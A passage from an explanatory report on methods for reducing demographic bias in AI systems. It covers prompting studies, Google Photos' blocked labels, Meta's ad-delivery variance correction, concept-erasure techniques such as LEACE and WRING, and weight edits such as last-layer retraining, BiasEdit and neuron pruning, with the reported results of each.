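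For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The model's selection bias is the average size of these differences, regardless of direction, and 0 is ideal. They first measured it from the model's own continuation of the text, which they call intrinsic bias, and then measured it again after turning the task into a multiple-choice question with "unknown" as an option.

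*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found that the two sets of 40 differences had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models tested. On a separate question-answering task, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

Prompting can reduce bias even when the correlation is high. A high correlation means that the same occupations remain the most male or the most female, while selection bias measures how strong the skew is. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Llama 3 70B came close to this. Its selection bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the task became a question, while the correlation stayed at 0.94.

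The researchers then tried to reduce the bias with different prompts. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt | Selection bias | Correlation with intrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Request to promote gender equality | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Request to explain possible stereotypes before answering | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| 100 counter-stereotyped examples, mostly of the worst occupations | 15.1% | 0.91 |
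| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Statement that most workers in each occupation are of the less expected gender | 9.3% | −0.47 |
| Statement that all of them are | 18.1% | −0.62 |

Plain instructions had little effect in either direction. In the earlier study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), even telling the model to embrace misogyny raised its selection bias only from 27.8% to 32.8%.

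Placeholders worked best on this model, but on the other three the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. The negative correlations in the last two rows mean that the model's answers now favored the opposite stereotypes. When told that all the workers were of the less expected gender, it was right on 95% of the clear sentences that went against a stereotype but only 80% of those that agreed with one. Its bias was smaller on average but now ran in the opposite direction.

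Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt method worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. They suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts, but four models provide little evidence for this. Llama 3 70B, the best reasoner of the four, kept a correlation of 0.88 with the placeholders, while the smaller Llama 3 model dropped to 0.69. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may respond differently. But success in one test is weak evidence that a prompt will work in another, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added realistic details to hiring prompts, and the prompt may also affect other biases. An operator would need to test the exact prompt on the exact model and task.

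### Blocked labels in Google Photos

An operator can also forbid particular outputs. In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show, had labelled photographs of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label.

In January 2018 the magazine *Wired* tested Google Photos on tens of thousands of pictures, many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. When *The New York Times* tested the app again in 2023, it still could not find a gorilla.

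The block reliably keeps those words off people's photographs, whatever the model computes. It does so by disabling the function for everyone, including users with pictures from the zoo. It also makes the underlying fault harder to study, because the app never shows the label and people outside Google can't use it to find out whether the company has fixed the confusion. Blocking suits a short list of unacceptable words. It would not help with a hiring model, where the fault lies in which applicants the model selects and the employer still needs it to select someone.

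### Meta's housing ads

The most closely watched repair of this kind is Meta's Variance Reduction System, which the Justice Department said would operate on all housing ads across Meta's platforms. Meta built it under a settlement with the US government, which alleged in June 2022 that Meta's algorithms for choosing who sees housing ads relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*.

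For each ad, the system compares two sets of shares. One is each group's share of all the ads that eligible users have recently seen, where eligible means that they fit the advertiser's chosen audience. The other is the group's share of the times this particular ad has appeared, which advertisers call impressions. The variance is

$$\frac12\sum_{g}\left|\,\text{eligible share}_g-\text{delivered share}_g\,\right|.$$

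If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and receive 60% of an ad's impressions, the variance for sex is 10%. Meta does not record users' race, so it estimates it from surname and postcode.

The correction works through the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Meta ranks the competing ads by

$$\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{ad quality},$$

where the action rate is the predicted chance that this user will, for instance, click. The system multiplies the bid by a factor that raises or lowers the ad's chance of winning, depending on which groups have seen too little of it so far. It leaves the predicted action rates as they are.

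The consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed as reviewer with the Justice Department's consent, checks whether enough ads stay under the agreed limits. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for May to August 2024, counting only ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

| Characteristic | Variance limit | Required share of ads within the limit | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
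| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but Guidehouse calculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also noted that the results for race are sensitive to the confidence threshold Meta uses when assigning people to groups by estimated race.

An independent test supports the main result. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought pairs of identical ads for things such as a hair product, golf and university courses. They declared one ad in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. In all 18 pairs they used to study race, the racial variance was above 10% for the undeclared ad and below 10% for the declared one. It was below 5% for 15 of the declared ads. They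 had to estimate the eligible shares by averaging the declared ads, which somewhat understates those ads' variance, but such different ads are very unlikely to have reached similar audiences by chance.

The targets don't cover an ad's total reach or its cost. In the same test, the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost the advertiser 12.0% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, the number of people reached fell in both groups. This is levelling down, in which a gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also warns that Meta could meet the targets this way. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative that splits an ad's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so fairer delivery doesn't require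 these losses.

Part of the problem is that variance counts impressions, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would score a perfect zero. The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. Up to 19% of the larger ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, and in a sample of political ads on Meta's platforms, the biggest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore comply while leaving most impressions uncorrected, although Imana and colleagues have no evidence that it does.

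In July 2023 Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend the system beyond housing, and the company later applied it to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad, Black users made up 43 to 44% of its audience when it was declared as a housing ad, 55 to 60% when it was declared as a job or credit ad, and 60 to 65% with no declaration. The comparison used only one ad, but it shows about as directly as an outsider could that the system suppresses the skew, which returned when the advertiser declared no category. Meta's duty under the settlement to keep correcting the bids was due to end with the settlement's term on 27 June 2026.

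## Erasing a concept from the model's internal representations

Concept erasure changes a model's internal computation, which prompts, cutoffs and blocked words leave as it was. An operator that runs the model itself can edit the activations as they pass through the layers so that a chosen attribute, such as gender, can no longer be read from them. If this worked completely, the later layers would have no information about gender to act on, however the prompt was worded.

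### Attributes as directions

The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Some attributes correspond to a direction in that space. Researchers studied this early on in word embeddings, an older technique that gives every word one fixed list of numbers. In the embedding that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined, each word has 300 numbers, which came from training on Google News articles. The step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen":

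$$\text{woman}-\text{man}\approx\text{queen}-\text{king}.$$

The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

To find the gender direction, researchers compare words or texts that differ only in gender. A single pair of words is unreliable, partly because "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and found the direction that accounted for most of the variation in the differences. With a language model, researchers can use whole texts, such as CVs with male names and the same CVs with female names. They run the model on both sets, average the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other.

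Projection then removes whatever part of an activation lies along that direction. If $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $a$ is the activation, the edited activation is

$$a'=a-(a\cdot u)\,u.$$

Let $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $a=(2,\,1)$. The component of $a$ along $u$ is $0.6\times2+0.8\times1=2.0$. Subtracting $2.0\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(1.2,\,1.6)$ from $a$ leaves $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, whose component along $u$ is $0.48-0.48=0$. After the edit, the component along $u$ is zero for every input, so a computation that uses only that component gets no information about the input.

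Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for every word except those that refer to one gender by definition, such as "mother". They wanted to keep legitimate associations, such as "ovarian cancer" with "she" and "prostate cancer" with "he", a pairing that crowdworkers judged appropriate. They also adjusted the gendered pairs so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather". By their measure, no direct bias remained.

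### Clusters that survive projection

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found gender associations that the measure had missed. They took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words in the original embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm given no information about gender split the debiased versions into two groups, which matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

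The clusters survive because removing one direction hardly changes which words are close to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A CV scorer that learned to mark down one of these words would tend to mark down the others too. Bolukbasi and colleagues had estimated that gender explained 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", but they had not measured how much of this indirect bias remained after debiasing.

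Gonen and Goldberg also tested an embedding that other researchers had trained from scratch to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users could then drop. The clusters matched gender for 85.6% of the words, and the classifier was 96.5% accurate. Training from scratch did not solve the problem, because it relied on the same narrow definition of bias.

### Repeated projection

If gender is spread over many directions, a method can remove them in turn. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) does this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this on what is left until no linear classifier does better than chance. On word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced the linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0%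 accuracy.

Each round of INLP also deletes at least one dimension, which may have held other useful information. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) reports using INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, yet linear classifiers still did better than guessing the most common class. One well-chosen projection may be enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection based on the groups' average vectors hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

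### The LEACE guarantee

A linear reader computes a weighted sum of the activations, $w\cdot x+c$, so its average output for a group depends only on the group's average activation. Belrose and colleagues proved that if men and women have the same average activation, no linear reader can predict gender with a lower loss than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss function, including the usual ones for training classifiers. If the averages differ, some linear reader can do better.

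Their method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\bar{x}).$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two groups, LEACE removes a single direction.

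Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a classifier that predicts people's professions from BERT's activations for their biographies. The gap in true positive rates between men and women, combined over all professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they then refitted the classifier to the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

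The refitted classifier was linear, so the theorem still applied to it. But the theorem concerns averages over the whole dataset, while the gap compares men and women within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that gender might still be readable among the nurses in a dataset even if it was unreadable across the dataset as a whole. So in their own profession experiments, they trained each round's classifier on members of one profession at a time.

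Operators can also use erasure to measure how much a model depends on a feature. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, an open language model from Meta. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An operator could run the same comparison on a hiring model to measure how much it relies on gender.

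### Non-linear readers and proxies

Two groups can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. Suppose one number in the activations is always 0 for men, but −1 for half the women and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from it, but squaring the number gives 0 for every man and 1 for every woman. The later layers of a neural network are non-linear and could do something similar.

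*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to close this gap by using a neural network instead of a linear classifier to choose what to remove. But Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every non-linear classifier without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They note that earlier erasers built to stop one kind of non-linear classifier did not work well against others.

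Erasing gender at one layer does not remove proxies for it, such as the hobbies and clubs on the CV, and a later layer may combine these into a new estimate of gender. Belrose and colleagues' procedure for erasing a concept from a whole model addresses this by editing the layers in order, so that each edit accounts for the ones before it, but it still only prevents linear classifiers from recovering the concept.

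The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the averages. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe trained on those data will score at chance by construction, so the result is not evidence about new inputs. A better check is to test for the attribute in fresh data with a non-linear probe, both overall and within each profession or diagnosis.

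### An internal edit for hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks studied models' decisions rather than whether a probe could still find race or gender. Realistic details about the employer undid their anti-bias instructions. Mistral's racial gap widened from about 2 points to 11, and gaps across the study reached up to 12 points. They suspected that the diversity language in the description of one employer, Meta, was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted it from the prompts for three commercial models.

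In the notation used above, their internal edit is

$$a'=a-(a\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

Here $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average components along $u$. If those averages were 1.5 and −0.5 in the two-dimensional example, $b$ would be 0.5 and the activation $(2,\,1)$ would become $(1.1,\,-0.2)$. Setting the component to zero instead of $b$ left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Applying the midpoint edit at every layer and every word nearly eliminated the gaps.

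The most persuasive evidence is that the edit carried over well to new material. The directions came from short invented scenarios that identified people mainly by name, but the edit also worked on real CVs. It worked even when the researchers removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The unedited models had favoured candidates from the Black colleges, a bias that a filter hiding only names would have missed.

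The edit's side effects varied between models. The table gives each model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the share of all candidates each model recommended for interview when given the realistic prompt.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
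| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of the bias. That explanation seems incomplete for Gemma-3 12B. Its interview rate rose by 13.5 points, more than the largest gap between groups in the study's averaged results, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient in general. An employer would have to adjust for the added leniency.

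Karvonen and Marks cite less encouraging results from Nguyen and Tan, who erased race-related directions from two smaller models. Bias fell by only about half, and the edit transferred poorly between prompt templates. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white, male and female candidates, mostly without detailed job descriptions. They also say that their edit does not necessarily erase everything the model represents about race or gender. It suppresses bias much more robustly than a prompt does, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the old decisions would return if someone switched it off.

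### Rotating instead of deleting

Deleting one bias can strengthen another. *WRING Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens in CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. A search for "a loyal dog" returns the images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the text's embedding. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and calculating it involves dividing by their lengths.

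Projection shortens the vector, so whatever is left counts for more. For any concept at right angles to the deleted one, projection multiplies the existing bias by

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert v-Pv\rVert},$$

where $v$ is the embedding and $Pv$ is the part that projection deletes. In the two-dimensional example, the length falls from $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ to 1, so the factor is 2.24. That is an extreme case. If the deleted part made up 20% of the squared length, the factor would be $1/\sqrt{0.8}\approx1.12$. When the two concepts overlap, a second term can add to the other bias or reduce it, which makes the effect harder to predict.

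WRING, short for Weighted Rotational DebiasING, avoids the shortening. It gives each group its own direction, for example one for dogs indoors and one for dogs outdoors. It then replaces the deleted part with a vector of the same length that is equally similar to every group:

$$v'=v-Pv+\lVert Pv\rVert\,w.$$

Here $w$ is a unit vector in the span of the group directions. Suppose "indoors", "outdoors" and "labrador" are three perpendicular directions and the embedding is $(4,\,3,\,5)$.

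| Embedding | Similarity to indoors | Similarity to outdoors | Similarity to labrador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (4, 3, 5) | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| After projection, (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| After WRING, (3.54, 3.54, 5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Both methods remove the preference for indoor pictures, but projection also turns the query into a search for labradors.

Gerych and colleagues compared the methods on three CLIP models and four collections of images. One baseline was the projection method from *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023), which finds the directions from text. The bias measure was the largest difference between a group's share of the top search results and its share of the collection. In one test, with words about appearance and the FairFace collection of faces, projection along directions found from images reduced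 gender bias from 8.4 points to 2.1, and WRING reduced it to 2.4. Racial bias, which neither method targeted, changed by 2.36 on the study's scale after projection and by 0.17 after WRING.

The difference was larger on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. When the researchers corrected racial bias for words about behaviour, the gender bias changed by 20.5 on the same scale after projection and by 0.5 after WRING. These figures show only the size of the change, so some of the changes under projection may have been improvements. On the dog photographs, the two methods sometimes performed about equally.

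A separate test used CLIP to classify hair colour after a correction for gender. The results were more mixed, with these accuracy gaps between groups in percentage points.

| Attribute | No repair | Projection | WRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 17.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| Age | 1.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Skin tone | 5.3 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Nose shape | 5.0 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

WRING did best on gender, its target, but the skin-tone gap widened by 3.6 points, more than under projection. *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”* (MIT News, April 2026) reported that the method reduced the target bias "without increasing bias in other areas". That fits most of the search results but not this test. The method is mathematically guaranteed to preserve similarity scores only for concepts at right angles to the corrected one, and the guarantee does not cover accuracy.

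For now, WRING is largely limited to CLIP-type models, and Gerych told MIT News that generative language models are the next step. Extending it to them may not be simple. A CLIP search ranks results by similarity, so equal similarity to two groups is enough to rank them equally. A chat model passes its activations through further non-linear layers, which could still produce different results for the two groups.

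### When sex is also evidence

A hypothetical hospital model uses patients' notes to judge how urgently to treat the pain of a broken wrist and to diagnose pain in the lower abdomen. The model is biased if it gives different answers for men and women with the same wrist injury and the same reported pain. For abdominal pain, however, sex is evidence, because only someone with ovaries can have an ovarian cyst. Erasing sex from all the activations might reduce the bias in treating wrist pain, but it would make the model worse at diagnosing abdominal pain.

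Bolukbasi and colleagues could exempt words like "mother" because an embedding has a fixed vocabulary. A list of exempt words wouldn't work for the hospital, because the word "female" in the notes is relevant to diagnosis but not to the urgency of pain relief. But an edit to the activations, unlike a change to the weights, can be switched on for each request, so the hospital could erase sex for questions about pain relief and keep it for diagnosis.

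The two roles are harder to separate within a single question. Suppose a disease affects 70% of the men and 30% of the women in the hospital's records, and the hospital wants a linear score that detects the disease but reveals nothing more about sex. The score's average must then be the same for ill men and ill women, say $m_1$, and the same for healthy men and healthy women, say $m_0$. The difference between the averages for all men and all women is

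$$(0.7m_1+0.3m_0)-(0.3m_1+0.7m_0)=0.4\,(m_1-m_0).$$

LEACE requires this difference to be zero, which is possible only if $m_1=m_0$. The average score then no longer separates the ill from the healthy. He and colleagues prove more generally that when a binary diagnosis and a binary attribute are associated, global erasure that leaves any linear signal of the diagnosis must also leave the attribute, here sex, linearly readable among people with the same diagnosis.

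Their alternative, Task-Conditional LEACE, equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead of across all patients. They tested it on chest X-rays with three image models. The task was to diagnose a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear classifiers diagnosed the condition less well. The conditional version recovered most of that loss and left about as much information about tubes within each diagnosis as ordinary LEACE did, to within a preset margin.

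He and colleagues did not test the method on sex, but it could suit a disease that is more common in men when the model should judge each scan only by its signs of disease. It would not suit the abdominal pain example, because the model needs the patient's sex to work out the diagnosis. The method also requires records labelled with both sex and diagnosis. If a doctor asks in one message what is causing a patient's pain and how urgently to treat it, the model needs the patient's sex only for the first question, so the hospital would have to split the request in two.

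## Changing part of the weights

Changing the weights makes the repair part of the model, unlike editing the activations. An operator with access to the weights can do this for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining, if it can find a change that affects the bias and little else.

### Small adjustments to a trained network

Savani, White and Govindarajulu, in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020), looked for fairer weights close to the ones a network already has. They start with a trained network and a labelled validation set, and maximise

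$$\varphi=\begin{cases}\rho & \text{if }\mu<\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\rho$ is accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, and $\mu$ is a chosen measure of bias, such as the difference in selection rates. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the most bias the operator will accept, for example 0.05. A network whose bias exceeds $\varepsilon$ scores zero, however accurate it is.

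Their simplest method multiplies every weight by its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and then finds the best cutoff for the altered network. The operator repeats this many times and keeps the version with the highest score. A more systematic method uses an optimiser to adjust one layer at a time, since optimising the whole network this way would take too long.

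They also tried fine-tuning with gradients, as in ordinary training. The obstacle is that a difference in selection rates changes in jumps, whenever someone crosses the cutoff, so it has no useful gradient. Savani and colleagues therefore train another network, called a critic, to estimate the bias in a small batch of cases. The critic's estimate $\hat\mu$ changes smoothly with the weights, and fine-tuning minimises

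$$\max\{1,\ \lambda(|\hat\mu|-\varepsilon+\delta)+1\}\times\text{prediction loss},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strict the limit is and $\delta$ is a safety margin. While the estimated bias stays below $\varepsilon-\delta$, the network trains as usual. Above that level, the loss grows with the bias.

In tests on three standard fairness datasets and the CelebA photographs, adjusting the weights was much more effective than post-processing. The repaired network also uses one cutoff for everyone, which avoids the most visible objection to Hardt and colleagues' method. But a search through many versions can find one that only looks fair on the validation set by chance, so the operator should test the chosen version on fresh data.

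Savani and colleagues trained networks in the same way from different random seeds and found that they varied much more in bias than in accuracy. An operator that fine-tunes its own model could therefore repeat the fine-tuning a few times with different seeds and pick the least biased result before attempting any repair.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. Suppose the earlier layers of the waterbird classifier reduce a photograph to two numbers. The bird feature is $+1$ for a waterbird's shape and $-1$ for a landbird's, and the background feature is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. If the last layer gives these features weights of 1 and 2, a landbird on water scores $-1+2=1$, and the classifier calls it a waterbird. Changing the weights to 2 and 0 lowers the score to $-2$, so the classifier correctly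 calls it a landbird, with no change to the earlier layers.

Retraining the last layer works only if the network has already learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks on bird photographs in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. The table shows the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background, and the lowest for any kind of bird when plain grey replaced the background.

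| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary photographs | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of birds against the wrong background recognised birds almost as well as the other networks once the background was removed. It had learned the right feature but gave too much weight to the background.

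The repair discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small set of examples in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. The background does not predict the answer in that set, so giving it weight does not improve the new layer's predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new layer ten times on different balanced samples, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero, and average the results. They tested the method on four tasks with known shortcuts.

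| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a group, such as Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

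These results are close to those of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network and requires a group label for every training example. Retraining the last layer requires group labels only for the small balanced set. Once the features have been computed, retraining takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images. Average accuracy falls because the shortcut gives the right answer for most of the examples in the original mix.

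Retraining only the last layer cannot supply features that the earlier layers lack. Image classifiers tend to judge objects by texture, while people use shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard network followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without their normal textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained from scratch on such images reached 81.4%.

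In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the last layer gave a large improvement when the held-out set had a better balance of groups than the training set, and no improvement when the balance was the same. Several earlier studies had seemed to show that a balanced set was unnecessary, because retraining helped even on held-out data as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that this was because the network's features for its training examples had collapsed to a single point per class, so that fresh examples would give the last layer more varied features to learn from, but their experiments did not support this.

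Methods that appear to manage without group labels turn out to balance the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

$$e^{-\gamma\hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability the original model gave to the correct answer. (It also adjusts for the size of each class.) With $\gamma=4$, an example at $\hat p=0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one at $\hat p=0.9$. A model that relies on the background is usually wrong about landbirds on water, so these rare photographs get most of the weight. Hill and colleagues conclude that this is the main source of the gain. The operator therefore still needs group labels or some substitute for them, and the original model's mistakes are a good substitute only if the shortcut causes most of them.

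Benchmarks with one known shortcut may also overstate how well last-layer retraining works. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied it to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy for the worst-served group but that the classifier remained susceptible to spurious correlations. The earlier layers still compute the shortcut, so retraining the last layer suppresses the bias without removing it. Further training on biased data can therefore bring the bias back, as happened with the hair-colour classifier in *BiasFlow*.

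### Editing selected weights

A language model's last layer chooses among tens of thousands of words, so it is hard to retrain with a small balanced dataset. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes weights slightly deeper in the model, and trains small networks, called editors, to calculate the changes.

To decide where to edit, the researchers disrupted and restored activations, much as Yahia and colleagues did, and found that the feed-forward parts of several low and high layers strongly influenced stereotypes. (The feed-forward part of a layer transforms each word's activations separately.) Editing the low layers damaged the model's language more, probably because every later layer depends on them. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers edited one matrix in each of the last two layers.

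The editor needs a stereotyped sentence from StereoSet and its anti-stereotyped counterpart. Let $P_s$ and $P_a$ be the probabilities the edited model gives them. The debiasing loss is

$$\mathcal L_d=\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,P_a)+\mathrm{KL}(P_a\,\|\,P_s).$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The gradient of this loss shows how each selected weight would have to move to make the two sentences equally probable. The editor takes that gradient as input and outputs the change that the researchers add to the weights. A retention loss penalises any change in the probability of the meaningless version of the sentence, and training adjusts the editor to keep both losses low.

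These are the results for Llama 3 8B on StereoSet, where the ideal stereotype score is 50.

| Bias | Stereotype score, before | Stereotype score, after | Change in language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72.3 | 49.2 | −13.4 |
| Race | 65.0 | 53.5 | −11.8 |
| Religion | 60.9 | 51.1 | −10.0 |

*BiasEdit* describes the effect on language modelling as little or none, which is hard to reconcile with drops of 10 to 13 points. The damage to other abilities was smaller. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%, and accuracy on two other tests fell by less than 2 points. The retention loss does help, since correcting gender bias in GPT2-medium lowered the language modelling score by 52 points without it and by 9 points with it.

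The stereotype scores probably overstate the success. The editor computed its changes from batches of test sentences, so the scores mainly show that it can correct stereotypes it has been given. Xu and colleagues also tested the models with the key words replaced by synonyms. On these, the unedited Llama 3 scored 45.4 for gender, compared with 72.3 on the original words. Most of the bias had disappeared before the edit, so the synonym test provides little evidence about whether the correction generalises. For Mistral 7B, the edit moved the gender score on synonyms from 48.2 to 58.2, further from 50.

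### Subtracting a task vector

An editor has to learn which change to make. Task vectors get the change from ordinary fine-tuning. The operator takes a copy of the model, with weights $\theta_0$, and deliberately fine-tunes it on stereotyped text to produce weights $\theta_b$. The task vector is the difference, and the repair subtracts some multiple of it from the original:

$$\tau=\theta_b-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0-\lambda\tau.$$

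If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.56, then $\tau$ is 0.06, and with $\lambda=0.5$ the repaired weight is $0.50 - 0.5 \times 0.06 = 0.47$. The reasoning is that small weight changes have roughly proportional effects, so if a step in one direction makes the model more biased, a step in the opposite direction should make it less biased.

The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer, and too large a $\lambda$ can produce the opposite stereotype. The copy also learns other features of its training text, such as vocabulary, tone and sentence length, and subtraction reverses those too. An operator can limit this by fine-tuning a second copy on matching text without the stereotype and subtracting only the difference between the two copies. The repair is easy to apply, but anyone who has the vector can undo it just as easily by adding it back.

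### Pruning neurons

If a bias depended on a few neurons, the operator could switch them off. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Breaking Down Bias*, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and requests for advice about a named person. In one scenario, the model estimated different prices for a purchase depending on whether the person was called Hunter Becker, a typically white name, or Jamal Washington, a typically Black one.

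The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the weight that carries it forward and summing the results over the words of the prompt. They averaged the scores separately for prompts with Black names and prompts with white names, and ranked the neurons by each average. They then set to zero the neurons that ranked near the top for Black names but not for white names. They also tried removing whole attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, choosing those with the most attention from later words to the name. Removing neurons generally worked better.

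The average bias fell almost to zero when the prompts for choosing the neurons came from the same context as the test prompts. When the researchers chose neurons using financial decisions and tested the model on commercial transactions, the bias fell by only about 40%, so a $1,000 gap between the two names would still be about $600.

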